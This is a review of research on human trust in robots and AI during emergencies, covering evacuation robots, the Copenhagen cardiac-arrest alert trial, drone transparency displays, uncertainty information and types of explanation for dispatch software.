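Following the robot was not clearly a mistake in the main experiment either. It pointed to a real exit, and an evacuee could reasonably suppose that a building's emergency robot knew where the fire was. Wagner, Borenstein and Howard (2018) warn about this assumption in *Overtrust in the Robotic Age*, because a robot may lack the knowledge that people credit it with. Half of the volunteers had some reason to doubt the robot, because they had just seen it fail to find a room. The version with the dark room is the clearest case of over-trust, but it had one of the smallest groups of volunteers.

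### What one bad experience does

People gave up on a robot that performed badly much more readily when the danger was simulated on a screen. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, asked people online to escape from a virtual maze twice. Before each round, participants chose whether to have a robot guide them. The robot went straight to the exit, wandered for up to 90 seconds before finding it, or stopped in a corner with no exit in sight. They ran two experiments, with 106 and 129 people. One offered a cash bonus for speed, and the other simulated a threat to participants' survival. When the robot performed poorly, self-reported trust fell by 53%.

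That figure applies only to failures that people could recognise. In pilot tests, some participants followed a robot for more than 15 minutes while it searched everywhere except where the exit was. Others did not realise that a robot had failed when it repeatedly bumped into a wall. The researchers dropped these versions because the experiment took too long. Such failures still matter for emergency work, because a drone scanning the wrong building may look just as purposeful as one scanning the right one.

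*Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) describes a later virtual evacuation that tested how a robot's earlier mistakes and a crowd's movement affected whether people followed the robot. The robot first guided participants to a meeting room, with or without mistakes. When an emergency began, it offered to guide them to an exit on the right. Some participants also saw a crowd running to the left. In one design a single robot accompanied the participant to the exit, and in the other each robot directed the participant to the next robot. The table gives the share who followed the robot's guidance.

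| What the participant had seen | One robot leads to the exit | Robots direct people in turn |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake and no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| A mistake but no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No mistake, but a crowd going the other way | 45% | 2% |
| A mistake and a crowd going the other way | Under 12% | 3% |

When one robot led the way and no crowd was in sight, a mistake by the robot made people a fifth less likely to follow it, compared with about three quarters less likely when a crowd was running in the opposite direction. People seem to have acted on their doubts about the robot mainly when they could see an alternative. Participants in the smoke-filled hallway had no crowd to follow, which may be one reason why the robot's mistake made no difference there.

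The absence of a crowd cannot be the whole explanation, because a quarter of the virtual participants refused to follow even a faultless robot when there was no crowd. *The Development of Overtrust*, a psychological study of human–robot interaction, suggests that feeling in real danger may make people more likely to over-trust a robot, and that people in danger may shift responsibility for the decision onto it. No one has isolated either effect in these experiments. The virtual and physical studies also used different participants, payments and robots.

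The rates alone do not show whether trust was appropriate. If the crowd was running towards a blocked door, the people who ignored the robot trusted it too little. A low rate of following the robot could be as deadly as a high one. Wagner notes that after the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, some people were still at their desks six hours after the evacuation began.

There is little evidence from physical robots. Wagner writes that his laboratory had mixed results when it tried to confirm its simulations with physical experiments. In 2021 he knew of only one other team that had tested a physical robot on people in an evacuation, and about 12% of evacuees followed that robot. Because such experiments are difficult and costly, Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues (2022), in *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, used virtual reality to make simulated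 danger more convincing. The abstract of Wagner's 2024 University of Notre Dame talk, *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, repeats the conclusion that people tend to over-trust robots and refers to simulated, virtual-reality and physical experiments. Most of this evidence comes from Wagner and his collaborators, so an independent repetition of the 2016 fire experiment would be more useful than another simulation.

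### Cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial on real emergency calls in Copenhagen, run from September 2018 to December 2019 with dispatchers who were nurses or paramedics. During each call, a machine-learning model analysed the conversation and updated its estimate of the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. If the estimate passed a fixed threshold, a program randomly assigned the call to one of two groups. In the intervention group, a conspicuous alert appeared on the dispatcher's main screen. In the control group, the system recorded the time of the alert but did not show it.

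Dispatchers could ignore an alert. If they acted on it, the protocol required them to immediately send an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician.

The model processed 169,049 calls and flagged 5,847 of them. It did not process a quarter of all calls received because its servers had too little capacity. The researchers randomised 5,242 flagged calls and then excluded 4,588, mostly because the patient had not had a cardiac arrest, but also because someone had already started CPR. This left 654 flagged calls about confirmed arrests.

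| Flagged calls about confirmed arrests | Dispatchers without alerts (336 calls) | Dispatchers with alerts (318 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 90.5% | 93.1% |
| Average time until the dispatcher recognised it | 102 seconds | 103 seconds |
| Average time until the model flagged it | 80 seconds | 83 seconds |
| Dispatcher began CPR instructions | 61.9% | 64.8% |

The model flagged the cardiac arrests about 20 seconds before the dispatchers recognised them, but dispatchers who saw its alerts were no faster than those who did not. None of the differences between the two groups was statistically significant.

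Blomberg and colleagues compared the model with dispatchers on every call it had processed, including 1,110 about cardiac arrests. The model detected 85.0% of these arrests and dispatchers recognised 77.5%. Dispatchers saw an alert on some of these calls, so their figure does not measure how well they do without the model. The model also raised many more false alarms. Only 17.8% of its alerts were correct, compared with 55.8% of the calls that dispatchers judged to be arrests.

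The effect of the alerts is the difference between the two trial groups, in which dispatchers recognised 90.5% of arrests without alerts and 93.1% with them. The percentages for all calls, including the dispatchers' 77.5%, are not comparable with those in the table, because the trial groups contain only arrests that the model had already flagged, and these may have been easier for people to recognise too.

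The model was as accurate on live calls as it had been on recordings. It detected 85.0% of arrests and left 97.4% of other calls unflagged, compared with 84.1% and 97.3% in an earlier study of past calls. The results on recordings therefore predicted how accurate the model would be on live calls, but not how much it would help the dispatchers who used it.

### Why the alerts changed so little

This is partly because the dispatchers had little room to improve. Blomberg and colleagues designed the trial to detect a gain of 10 percentage points and wanted 712 calls to do so. Dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of the flagged arrests, so following every alert could have added only 9.5 points. The trial was also too small to rule out a modest benefit. A 95% confidence interval calculated from its counts runs from a loss of about 1.6 points to a gain of about 6.8.

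The timing is better evidence that dispatchers made little use of the alerts. On average, dispatchers recognised the arrest 20 seconds after an alert they could see and 22 seconds after one that was hidden from them. If they had acted on the alerts, those who saw them should have recognised the arrest much sooner. They seem to have carried on with their own questions and reached a conclusion at roughly the usual time.

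Blomberg and colleagues conclude that dispatchers did not comply with the alerts. The clearest examples are the 22 cardiac arrests that dispatchers missed with an alert on the screen. Dispatchers recognised the arrest in the other 296 calls with an alert, but nobody can tell whether they followed the alert or would have recognised the arrest without it.

False alarms are a plausible reason that dispatchers ignored the alerts. Researchers call this loss of attention the cry-wolf effect. Of the 2,581 calls in the intervention group, 2,122 were not cardiac arrests, so 82% of the alerts shown to dispatchers were wrong. An alert appeared in about one of every 65 calls the model processed, and a correct one in about one of every 370. The trial does not prove that false alarms caused dispatchers to ignore alerts, because every dispatcher worked with the same threshold and the same rate of false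 alarms. Testing this explanation would require varying that rate.

The trial design may have made the model look worse than it was. The system hid about half of the alerts at random, so a dispatcher who recognised an arrest without seeing an alert could not tell whether the model had missed it. The researchers acknowledge that dispatchers may also have learned from earlier alerts and become better at recognising arrests in the control group, which would have shrunk the difference between the groups.

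Lack of training and lack of explanations are other possible causes. The researchers wrote that, in hindsight, they should have taught the dispatchers more about the model. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the tool didn't explain its predictions. The trial didn't compare trained with untrained dispatchers, or explained with unexplained alerts, so it doesn't show whether more training or explanations would have helped.

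Whether the dispatchers trusted the model too little depends on the extra burden of following its alerts. If they had acted on every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances on full emergency runs. That would have increased such runs by 2.7%, with about 28 extra runs for each additional arrest recognised. The other false alerts would have added less to the burden, because those calls already received the full response for a cardiac arrest.

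Applying the rule for acting on an alert is misleading here if a service considers only the share of alerts that are correct. When 17.8% are correct, acting on an alert seems worthwhile if the benefit of a true alert is at least about 4.6 times the harm of a false one. But dispatchers recognise most of the flagged arrests unaided. If the service counts only the arrests they would otherwise miss, the benefit must be about 28 times the harm of an extra ambulance run, leaving aside the value of recognising the other arrests 20 seconds sooner. Acting on alerts might therefore be worthwhile in a city with spare ambulances but not in one where patients are already waiting.

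Ignoring an alert without asking another question about the patient's breathing looks like too little trust, but declining to send an ambulance on the alert alone may have been justified. Because the protocol linked the alert to sending an ambulance, we can't tell these two kinds of doubt apart from the recorded results.

The 2026 review by Lee, Kim and Chang found only two randomised trials since January 2021, so there is still little trial evidence to compare with Copenhagen's. Seattle's dispatchers reportedly do act on their prompts, but a suggestion to transfer a call to a nurse may be easier to accept than a cardiac arrest alert, because the transfer can also shorten the call.

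### Pressure and workload

Ambulance crews give reasons to expect both too much trust and too little. For *From 911 to Hospital*, Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 clinicians from municipal, private and volunteer ambulance services across the United States. The clinicians saw possible benefits for triage, coordination and training, but they also worried about unreliable technology, software that misses the context of a case, interruptions to their work, loss of professional autonomy, and legal and privacy problems.

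The interviews show that crews coordinate through situational awareness, which means noticing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. A paramedic who sees a patient's breathing change may prepare equipment before a colleague asks for it. Clinicians feared that AI would disturb this shared understanding, because even a correct prompt can draw one person's attention to a screen while the rest of the team watches the patient.

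Interviewees also described tunnel vision and "falling to the level of training" under stress. Similarly, Hou and colleagues cite a simulated cardiac case in which highly stressed paramedics still carried out well-rehearsed checklist steps but communicated less well and remembered less of the case. A crew that has never practised responding to an AI alert may therefore fall back on a routine that doesn't account for the alert.

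Time pressure can also increase reliance. Hou and colleagues cite studies in which people depended more on an AI's suggestions when they had little time to observe it beforehand, and followed it less blindly when they had enough time to decide after seeing its advice. They also review research that links stress to rejecting correct solutions. Both findings would make sense if pressure pushes people towards whatever takes the least extra thought. That would explain why people followed the robot in the smoky hallway and why staff in the Copenhagen call centre continued their usual interview, but this is only an interpretation, since neither experiment varied the time available.

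Workload raises the risk of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output instead of checking for oneself. A person may follow a wrong alert, or overlook a problem because no alert appeared. Hou and colleagues describe the second danger in ambulances. People notice failures more slowly when they monitor an automated system than when they do the task themselves, so a paramedic who leaves the vital signs to software may miss a subtle change in the patient. But clinicians often disregard tools they find cumbersome or slow. A busy crew might therefore rely too much on a monitor that works silently and ignore a program that requires typing.

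The Copenhagen trial could not show whether dispatchers relaxed when no alert appeared and so recognised fewer cardiac arrests. It randomised only the calls that the model flagged, so its comparison left out the roughly 15% of arrests that the model missed. A trial that gave the whole system to some dispatchers and withheld it from others could count both the arrests that alerts helped them find and those they missed because no alert appeared.

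### Instant trust and authority

A person waiting for rescue has no time to learn where a machine fails. Nichele, Weerawardhana and Lu (2025), in *Taking a leap of faith*, call the trust needed at that moment "instantaneous trust", which develops quickly, without the time and experience that usually support trust. Their example is an injured hiker stuck in a cave when a drone arrives and gives instructions for keeping warm.

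Between February and August 2023, 26 people who work in British rescue services answered a survey about how they gain the public's trust in an emergency, what stops people from following instructions, and what they think of letting autonomous systems give such instructions. Seventeen came from fire and rescue services and four were medical professionals. The others were three emergency managers and researchers, a cave rescuer and an operator of underwater systems.

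Nichele and colleagues used the answers to build a communication model with a verbal and a nonverbal part. The words should be concise, tell the person what is happening and help them understand their surroundings. The nonverbal signals should reinforce the words and convey credibility, consistency, reliability and a positive attitude. The drone might tell the hiker that the rescue service sent it, that a team is on its way and that the hiker should stay off the wet ground. Repeating the same instruction in a steady voice would support that message, but drifting about while speaking might undermine it.

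Respondents thought autonomous systems could help rescue work but raised concerns about accountability, adaptability, reliability and cost. The sample was small, self-selected and made up mostly of firefighters. Respondents reported what they believe persuades the people they rescue, but Nichele and colleagues did not test whether injured or frightened people comply more with a drone that follows the model.

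Earlier research by Weerawardhana and colleagues, on which the survey builds, examined whether people would comply with a robot in an emergency when it named a guarantor (the human responsible for it) or gave a guarantee (an assurance that the instruction was correct). Most participants complied. The guarantor's reputation and relevance to the emergency persuaded them most, and they did not need a guarantee. Naming the fire service as the guarantor can help people trust a correct instruction quickly, but it would also help persuade them to trust an incorrect one.

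Authority may have had a similar effect in the staged fire. The Georgia Tech Research Institute suggests that the robot became an authority figure for the volunteers. It carried an official-looking label and lit up when the alarm sounded. In his 2021 article, Wagner recommends that evacuation robots look and act authoritative, with emergency lights and forceful gestures, so that people comply. He also insists that developers show such a robot will do no harm before anyone deploys it. This safety requirement has to be met first, because people are more likely to follow an authoritative robot whether it is right or wrong.

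Human authorities can also be wrong. Wagner recalls that during the 2001 attack on the World Trade Center, evacuees heard announcements over the public address system instructing them to return to their desks. A robot that was physically present and repeated such an instruction might be harder to disobey than a loudspeaker.

Explanations do not necessarily keep people from trusting a robot too much. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) simulated an evacuation in which a robot and a crowd went different ways. They found that explanations made people more likely to follow the robot, even when the explanations contained no useful information.

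### What people say and what they do

Questionnaires sometimes predict reliance well. In the maze experiments, self-reported trust and the decision to use the robot had a phi coefficient of 0.745, on a scale where 0 means no association between two yes-or-no answers and 1 means a perfect match. If half of the participants had trusted the robot and half had used it, this would mean that trust and use matched for about 87% of them.

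The agreement is partly a product of the method. Participants answered the questions after deciding whether to use the robot and acting on that decision, and people like their answers to fit their actions. One statement read "My decision to use the robot shows that I trusted the robot." Robinette, Howard and Wagner did let participants answer that trust had played no part in the decision, after pilot tests showed that some took disagreement to mean active distrust.

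In other experiments, Wagner tracked participants' movements in virtual evacuations and found that these often conflicted with what participants said they had done. Some who ended up with the crowd had first moved towards the robot's exit. Researchers who asked only whom participants had followed would miss this hesitation, which may delay escape from a real fire by several seconds.

People may also comply with a robot they find suspicious. Wagner's slides summarise a 2017 experiment by Booth and colleagues, in which a robot asked students to let it through a secure door. The students had recently received a security warning and did not know they were in an experiment. When the robot had an excuse, 80% opened the door. In interviews afterwards, 15 students said they had considered that the robot might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them had let it in. Those 13 complied without much trust,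 so counting opened doors would overstate how much the students trusted the robot.

The ambulance interviews and the UK survey are less direct evidence of behaviour than any of these experiments, because they mostly record what respondents expected of systems they had not yet used. A paramedic who says she would never let software choose a hospital may accept its suggestion at the end of a long shift, and another who welcomes the idea may switch the program off after two bad suggestions. These answers are good evidence of what crews worry about and how their work is organised, which designers need to know, but they cannot show how often crews would rely on a system.

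Of the studies described here, only the Copenhagen trial measured what professionals did in real emergencies, and the dispatchers were not asked whether they trusted the model. They may have failed to act on alerts because they distrusted them, were confident in their own questions or did not notice the screen. Each cause would need a different remedy. A dispatch centre could tell them apart by recording what dispatchers do after an alert and asking a sample of them, soon after the call, whether they noticed it and why they acted as they did.

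## Transparency about a system's state and limits

Some of San Diego's dispatchers thought they needed permission from Hyper, a call-answering agent, to send a deputy. Transparency about what a system is doing, what it can do and what information it lacks could prevent such misunderstandings. For example, a search drone's camera cannot show whether someone is lying under trees that block its view, and the pilot needs to know that.

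An explanation is narrower than transparency about a system's state and limits, because it gives the reasons for one output, such as why a drone marked a particular warm shape as a person. A pilot can know that the drone often misses people under trees without knowing why it marked that shape. Publishing a system's code or training data is also different, because it lets outside specialists examine the system, but a pilot cannot read code during a search, and code does not show how well the system works in real emergencies.

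Some developers cannot make a system fully transparent, or do not want to. *Interrogating the Black Box* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and Nieves, 2021) lists several reasons: the algorithm may be hard to explain, the work may cost too much, a company may want to protect trade secrets, and revealing the inputs may violate someone's privacy. A rescue drone's inputs include video of injured people, so the privacy concern is serious. None of these reasons would prevent a service from giving its pilots a plain list of the conditions in which the drone has failed.

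### What a search drone's display could show

An influential model of transparency came from the US Army Research Laboratory. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) defines transparency as how well an interface helps an operator understand an agent's intent, performance, plans and reasoning. The model builds on the theory of situational awareness and has three levels of information about a machine, which help an operator notice what it is doing, understand why and anticipate the result.

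Suppose a drone is searching a hillside for a missing walker. At level 1, the display shows the drone's current state, its goal and the action it proposes. The pilot sees the drone's position, its remaining battery charge of 40% and its plan to search the northern gully next.

Level 2 adds the drone's reasoning and the constraints behind the plan. The drone has chosen the gully because its software rates it the most likely place to find the walker, and it is avoiding the ridge because of strong wind.

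Level 3 adds the projected outcome, the likelihood of success and the uncertainty of these projections. The drone projects that it will finish the gully in 12 minutes with 15% of its battery left. It estimates a 60% chance of detecting the walker if they are there, but marks this figure as uncertain because it has little data on such dense trees.

Level 2 overlaps with explainability, but it also helps the pilot notice a bad assumption. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), which reviews three research programmes based on the model, points out that a person may know that one of the agent's constraints no longer matters. For instance, if the wind has dropped, the pilot can tell the drone to include the ridge. The article also extends the model to two-way information flow, so that a robot shows its estimate of what its human teammates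 are doing. If the drone shows a ground team in the wrong valley, the pilot can correct it.

Operators do not always need all three levels. Chen and colleagues suggested that the proposed action and its projected outcome may be enough when time is short. They expected extra information to increase workload, and proposed that the system reduce the workload by doing some of the calculation, such as estimating the chance of success.

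A display that reveals a system to be unreliable should lower trust in it, so transparency does not necessarily raise trust. An experiment that measures only whether trust went up therefore cannot show that a display works.

### Different information for different people

A bystander on the hillside would have little use for the pilot's display. IEEE 7001-2021, the engineering association IEEE's standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, accounts for such differences by setting separate levels, from 0 to 5, for users, the general public, safety certifiers, incident investigators and expert advisers in legal proceedings. For users, the lower levels require documentation and training material. Higher levels require the system to explain, on request, what it has just done or what it would do in a given situation. An assessor can test whether a system meets each level.

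A fire service could therefore demand a high level of transparency for its pilots and for investigators, and a lower one for passers-by. Aler Tubella and colleagues, who discuss the draft standard, see this grading as a way to work around the obstacles to full transparency. They add that grading does not remove the technical difficulties or the cost of finding a new method for nearly every kind of AI. Passing such a test shows only that the information is available, and people under stress may still not notice or understand it.

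They also distinguish information that users receive during operation, which lets them adjust their trust in time, from logs that someone reviews after an incident. An investigator with weeks to spend can use far more detail than a commander with seconds. For a drone at a fire, the needs might look like this:

| Person | What they need to know | A suitable form |
|---|---|---|
| Drone operator | Position, battery, next action, sensor faults and when to take control | A live display with few alerts |
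| Commander | Which areas the drone has searched, what it may have missed and what should change the plan | A short summary from the operator, with video to replay |
| Bystander | Who sent the drone, whether it is addressing them and what to do | Clear markings, a light and one short instruction |
| Investigator | What the drone sensed, recommended and did, and what the operator saw | A log with times and software versions |

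Operators may most urgently need to know when to take control. In the 2025 workshop paper *Navigating Partial Automation in Firefighting with Drones*, Boonyard, Jouffrais and colleagues warn that an automated system may detect a sudden rise in temperature without clearly signalling that a person should take over. They recommend countdown timers and signals that combine sight, sound and touch, but do not test these ideas in the paper.

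### Drones at two Swiss fire exercises

In *Firefighters' Perceptions on Collaboration and Interaction with Autonomous Drones*, Li, Katsiuba and colleagues (2024) from the University of Zurich observed how firefighters and bystanders reacted to drones. They joined two Swiss volunteer fire departments for realistic exercises in autumn 2022. One exercise used a smoke machine in a building and the other a real fire in a forest. Of the 95 participants, 67 were firefighters or commanders, 22 played bystanders and six played victims. Some bystanders played volleyball behind the building, so that at first they did not notice the emergency.

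Two drones took off from a base about 1,500 metres away one minute after the alarm, while the firefighters needed another 15 to 20 minutes to arrive. The larger drone filmed from above and addressed people through a loudspeaker and a spotlight. The researchers designed it to turn towards the people it was addressing and flash the light twice. The smaller drone searched for victims. A drone officer beside the commander followed live video, a map and notifications on a tablet and passed on the relevant information.

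Hidden operators controlled the drones, which seemed to fly themselves. The trials therefore show how people react to drones they believe are autonomous, but provide little evidence of how well an autonomous drone would perform.

In 50 interviews afterwards, nobody objected to the lights. They led firefighters to victims in the dark and made the drones more credible to bystanders. One bystander noted that a beam shows the exact spot, while a mark on a map could be a few trees off. A light also stays visible until the crew reaches it, so firefighters do not have to take in the information immediately or remember it while they work.

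Firefighters valued the drone's spoken messages for moving uninjured people out of danger, but two participants found it hard to tell whom the drone was addressing. One described an instruction to go along a fence where two groups were standing, which could have sent them towards each other. Li and colleagues suggest lighting up the intended group while the message plays.

The tablet also caused information overload. After the first trial, its user stressed that they needed to find crucial messages quickly under pressure and review them later. The researchers added a priority list that highlighted essential messages, and firefighters in the second trial liked the pop-up that appeared when a drone found a victim. They also wanted to rewind and enlarge the video. The lights probably worked well because, unlike a crowded screen, each gave one simple message that stayed in place.

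Commanders and bystanders disagreed about how much a drone should tell the public. The commander at the building fire wanted to withhold details that might cause panic, such as the presence of children inside. Bystanders wanted more than bare instructions, partly because they did not see the drone as a representative of the fire service. They suggested putting blue lights or fire service symbols on the drone and announcing its use in local media beforehand. People would then know that the fire service had sent the drone without needing extra messages during a fire, and the commander could still withhold the frightening details.

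Most of the firefighters did not fully understand what the drones could and could not do, which made them less confident. One commander said he would not take a drone on a mission before practising with it ten times. A crew can learn far more about a drone's limits by practising than anyone could take in from a screen during a fire.

The researchers did not measure how quickly or accurately people acted on lights, speech or the tablet. Only two people gave feedback on the tablet, and volunteers in two Swiss towns may differ from professional crews. However, interviews in Thailand gave similar results. Boonyard and colleagues report that Thai firefighters often preferred updates from a dedicated drone pilot to relying on the drone alone, because its alerts could be ambiguous and the pilot could confirm them. A commander in the Swiss trials also wanted a team member to handle the video and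 messages. That person can filter out irrelevant information, but the commander then depends on their judgement as well as on the drone.

### Whether showing uncertainty helps

Displays often mix several kinds of information about how far to rely on a system. Cancro, Pan and Foulds (2022), in *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You*, separate past performance, confidence and uncertainty. Past performance is how often the system has been right, overall or in similar cases. Confidence is the system's estimate of how likely this particular output is to be right. Uncertainty is an estimate of what is unknown, because events are unpredictable or the system has too little data. They point out that a user who knows a system was 99% accurate in tests still cannot tell whether the current case is the one in a hundred that it gets wrong.

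Accurate estimates of how likely each output is to be correct can improve decisions even if the system gets no better. Suppose a drone raises 100 alerts about possible survivors, 70 of them correct, and sending a crew is worthwhile only if an alert has at least a 60% chance of being correct. A commander who knows only that 70% of alerts are correct sends a crew every time, and 30 crews find nobody.

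Now suppose the display accurately marks 50 of the alerts as 90% certain and the other 50 as 50% certain. The commander sends crews to the stronger alerts, 45 of which are correct, and has the drone take a closer look at the rest. Only five crews find nobody on the first round, but crews respond later to the 25 correct alerts in the weaker group.

Experiments support showing users a system's uncertainty, but some have found that this information takes time and effort to use. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* cites a 2014 study by Helldin and colleagues in which people used an automated classifier to identify targets. When they saw its sensors' accuracy and uncertainty, they classified more targets correctly and trusted it more, but took longer to decide and had a higher workload. In a 2016 study by Mercado and colleagues, performance and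 trust rose as a planning agent became more transparent, without an increase in decision time or workload.

The same article describes an experiment with a simulated robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. Participants watched a virtual scene for threats while tracking the robot on four versions of its display. The simplest showed basic information, and the others successively added reasoning, predictions and uncertainty. Participants understood and anticipated the robot better once the display included predictions. Adding uncertainty brought no further benefit, and trust fell slightly but not significantly. Workload did not differ between the versions.

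Participants in that study had to understand what the robot was doing, which may not have required them to know how certain its information was. A drone pilot deciding whether to search a gully again can directly use information about uncertainty, so the result does not show that it is useless to pilots.

The review *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025) also notes that transparency based on this model increased workload and slowed decisions under some conditions. A delay of a few seconds matters much more to a dispatcher on a cardiac arrest call than to someone planning a day's search. Before adding an uncertainty figure to a display, a service should know which decision it could change and how long people take to use it.

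### When more detail stops helping

*Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) reports that people consistently performed better with more transparent agents and saw them as more trustworthy. A simulated wilderness search in *Transparency, trust, and level of detail in user interface design* (Wang, 2023) suggests that these benefits have limits. Wang asked 25 students to assign four search teams to parts of a map, using a model that estimates where a lost person is likely to be.

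Each student worked with four displays. The simplest drew rings around the starting point of the search, and another shaded each search area by probability. A heat map showed finer differences within each area. The most detailed display drew the paths of simulated lost people, which indicated how the model reached its estimates. Students then rated how well they understood the model and how much they trusted it. The table gives the median ratings on a seven-point scale.

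| Display | Understanding | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Rings | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Shaded search areas | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Heat map | 5.8 | 5.2 |
| Simulated paths | 5.0 | 5.3 |

Students felt they understood the model less well from the simulated paths than from the heat map, even though the paths gave more information. They also took about a third longer on each round of assignments with the paths. They tended to find the lost person in fewer rounds with the paths or the heat map than with the rings, but the evidence was weak.

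Trust was lower with the rings than with the other displays, among which it did not differ significantly. Wang suggests that people may take any reasonable disclosure as a sign of goodwill. Perceived goodwill would be a poor reason to trust a search model. Similarly, in the simulated evacuation, explanations with no useful information still made people more likely to follow a robot. Ratings for understanding and trust were strongly correlated (0.81, where 1 is a perfect correlation), so students may barely have distinguished between them.

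In a second experiment by Wang, however, the most detailed of the fixed displays received the highest ratings for both transparency and trust. Wang also tested a display that changed its level of detail according to the user's current trust. With this display, trust grew about as fast and levelled off about as high as with the most detailed one. Such a display could spare a busy coordinator some reading, but because it adjusts itself to build trust, it could build trust even when the model is unreliable. Adjusting the detail to the coordinator's workload instead would avoid that problem.

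### Wrong confidence and unseen warnings

A system's confidence is an estimate and can be wrong. Cancro and colleagues argue that people should treat high confidence as useless when the input is probably unlike the data the system learned from. Suppose the drone's software learned to detect survivors from summer footage and is now searching in snow. It may still mark alerts as 90% certain when only half of them are correct. A commander who requires at least a 60% chance that an alert is correct before sending crews would then send them when another look was needed, and the high figure would discourage the commander from checking.

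A separate warning for unfamiliar images could help, although the software may fail to recognise them. A service can also compare the displayed confidence with what crews find. About nine in ten alerts marked 90% should be correct, and the service should check this separately for snow, smoke and darkness.

Some errors are not visible on a system's display. Philippi's *Trust and awareness in the context of search and rescue missions* describes a drone under development for partly collapsed buildings. It maps the interior and uses radar to tell a survivor's vital signs from other movements, such as a blowing curtain. A sensor failure or navigation problem is easy to notice, but the drone can also produce a map that looks complete and precise but is wrong.

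Philippi argues that search teams can still use such a drone responsibly, because they routinely check one source of information against others, such as dogs and listening devices. This is a good reason to keep those checks, but teams may make fewer of them once a drone has proved useful. A firefighter in the Swiss trials feared that people who heard the drone had found nothing would not look again themselves.

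People also overlook accurate information. Few of the volunteers in the smoke-filled hallway noticed the exit sign, and Copenhagen's dispatchers recognised cardiac arrests no sooner with an alert on the screen. If the dispatchers were not looking at the alerts, adding a confidence figure to each one would have made no difference. A service can check whether staff notice what a display shows by pausing a training exercise and asking them. It can also include a fault that only the display reveals and see who reacts.

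### Telling callers that they are speaking to a machine

Callers have no display, so an agent like Hyper that answers a non-emergency line should tell them at once that it is a machine and that they can ask for a person. They then know to describe things that a human might pick up from their tone of voice, and to ask for an operator if the agent misunderstands them. A caller who mistakes the agent for a trained operator might trust it for qualities it does not have.

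The announcement takes a few seconds, and some callers may hang up or choose to wait for a person. These drawbacks are probably small on a non-emergency line, and a service can measure them by counting abandoned calls and requests for an operator before and after it introduces the announcement.

There is less reason to tell callers about a classifier that only monitors the call while a human dispatcher handles it. Doing so during a cardiac arrest would delay help without giving the caller a useful choice. The service can instead tell the public in advance what the classifier does, how well it performs and what happens to the recordings. An AI system that coaches bystanders through CPR should identify itself because the caller acts directly on its instructions, but two or three words would be enough.

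Callers who know that a machine has answered still do not know whether it can understand their accent or recognise an urgent problem. They cannot test this during the call, so the service has to plan for the system's limits, for example by transferring callers to a person after the agent has twice failed to understand them. The Swiss bystanders wanted to know that the drone belonged to the fire service, and callers may likewise want to know which agency runs the agent and when a person will take over.

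## Explainability and the reasons behind an output

An explainable system can give the reasons for an output in terms that the person asking can understand. Verhagen (2026), in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, describes this as clarifying information that the system has disclosed. For example, a search robot that reports where it is going can explain that this is the closest unsearched area.

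The same output can need different explanations for different people. For *Attention to Context Is What xAI Needs*, Patel (2026) interviewed 26 people, including first responders, drivers, legal experts and AI developers, about crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot switched itself off shortly before the car hit a stationary emergency vehicle. Patel concludes that whether an explanation is adequate depends mainly on who is asking and what they will use it for. A firefighter might want to know why the car did not detect a parked fire engine, so that the crew can park more safely, while a lawyer might want to know why the driver got no earlier warning.

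### One call and four explanations

Suppose a woman calls about her father, who is sweating and has an aching jaw. She says calmly that he is talking normally and has no chest pain. He is having a heart attack, which does not always cause chest pain. Software scores the call's urgency at 32 out of 100, and the service puts every call below 40 in its low-priority queue. The table shows four explanations that the dispatcher might see.

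| Type of explanation | What the dispatcher would read |
|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Average call 50; no chest pain −17; talking normally −9; caller's calm voice −8; sweating +9; aching jaw +7; total 32 |
| Contrastive explanation | Low priority rather than urgent, because urgent heart cases usually involve chest pain |
| Counterfactual | With chest pain, this call would have been urgent |
| Language model's written rationale | The patient is alert and has no chest pain. His symptoms suggest indigestion, so a routine response is appropriate. |

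A feature attribution divides the score among the inputs. SHAP, a widely used method, starts from the average score and adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order. An input's contribution is the average change it makes:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of inputs, S is a set of inputs that does not include input i, and v(S) is the expected score given only the inputs in S. The sum runs over all such sets.

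Suppose sweating alone adds 4 points, an aching jaw alone adds 2, and the two together add 16. Sweating then adds 4 points if it is counted first and 14 if it is counted second, which averages 9. The aching jaw adds 2 if it is counted first and 12 if it is counted second, which averages 7.

These averages hide that most of the 16 points come from the combination, which the dispatcher most needs to notice. An attribution also shows which inputs changed the score, but not whether they should have. The daughter's calm voice lowered her father's score by 8 points, although it is no evidence about his heart.

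A contrastive explanation gives the reason for one output instead of another. The software compares an emergency call with typical calls in the other category and reports the differences that account for most of the gap between them. The choice of category can make the explanation misleading. For example, a caller might speak calmly and report no chest pain. The absence of chest pain stands out when the software compares the call with the most urgent heart cases, but the calm voice might stand out instead in a comparison with medium-priority calls, many of which do not involve chest pain either.

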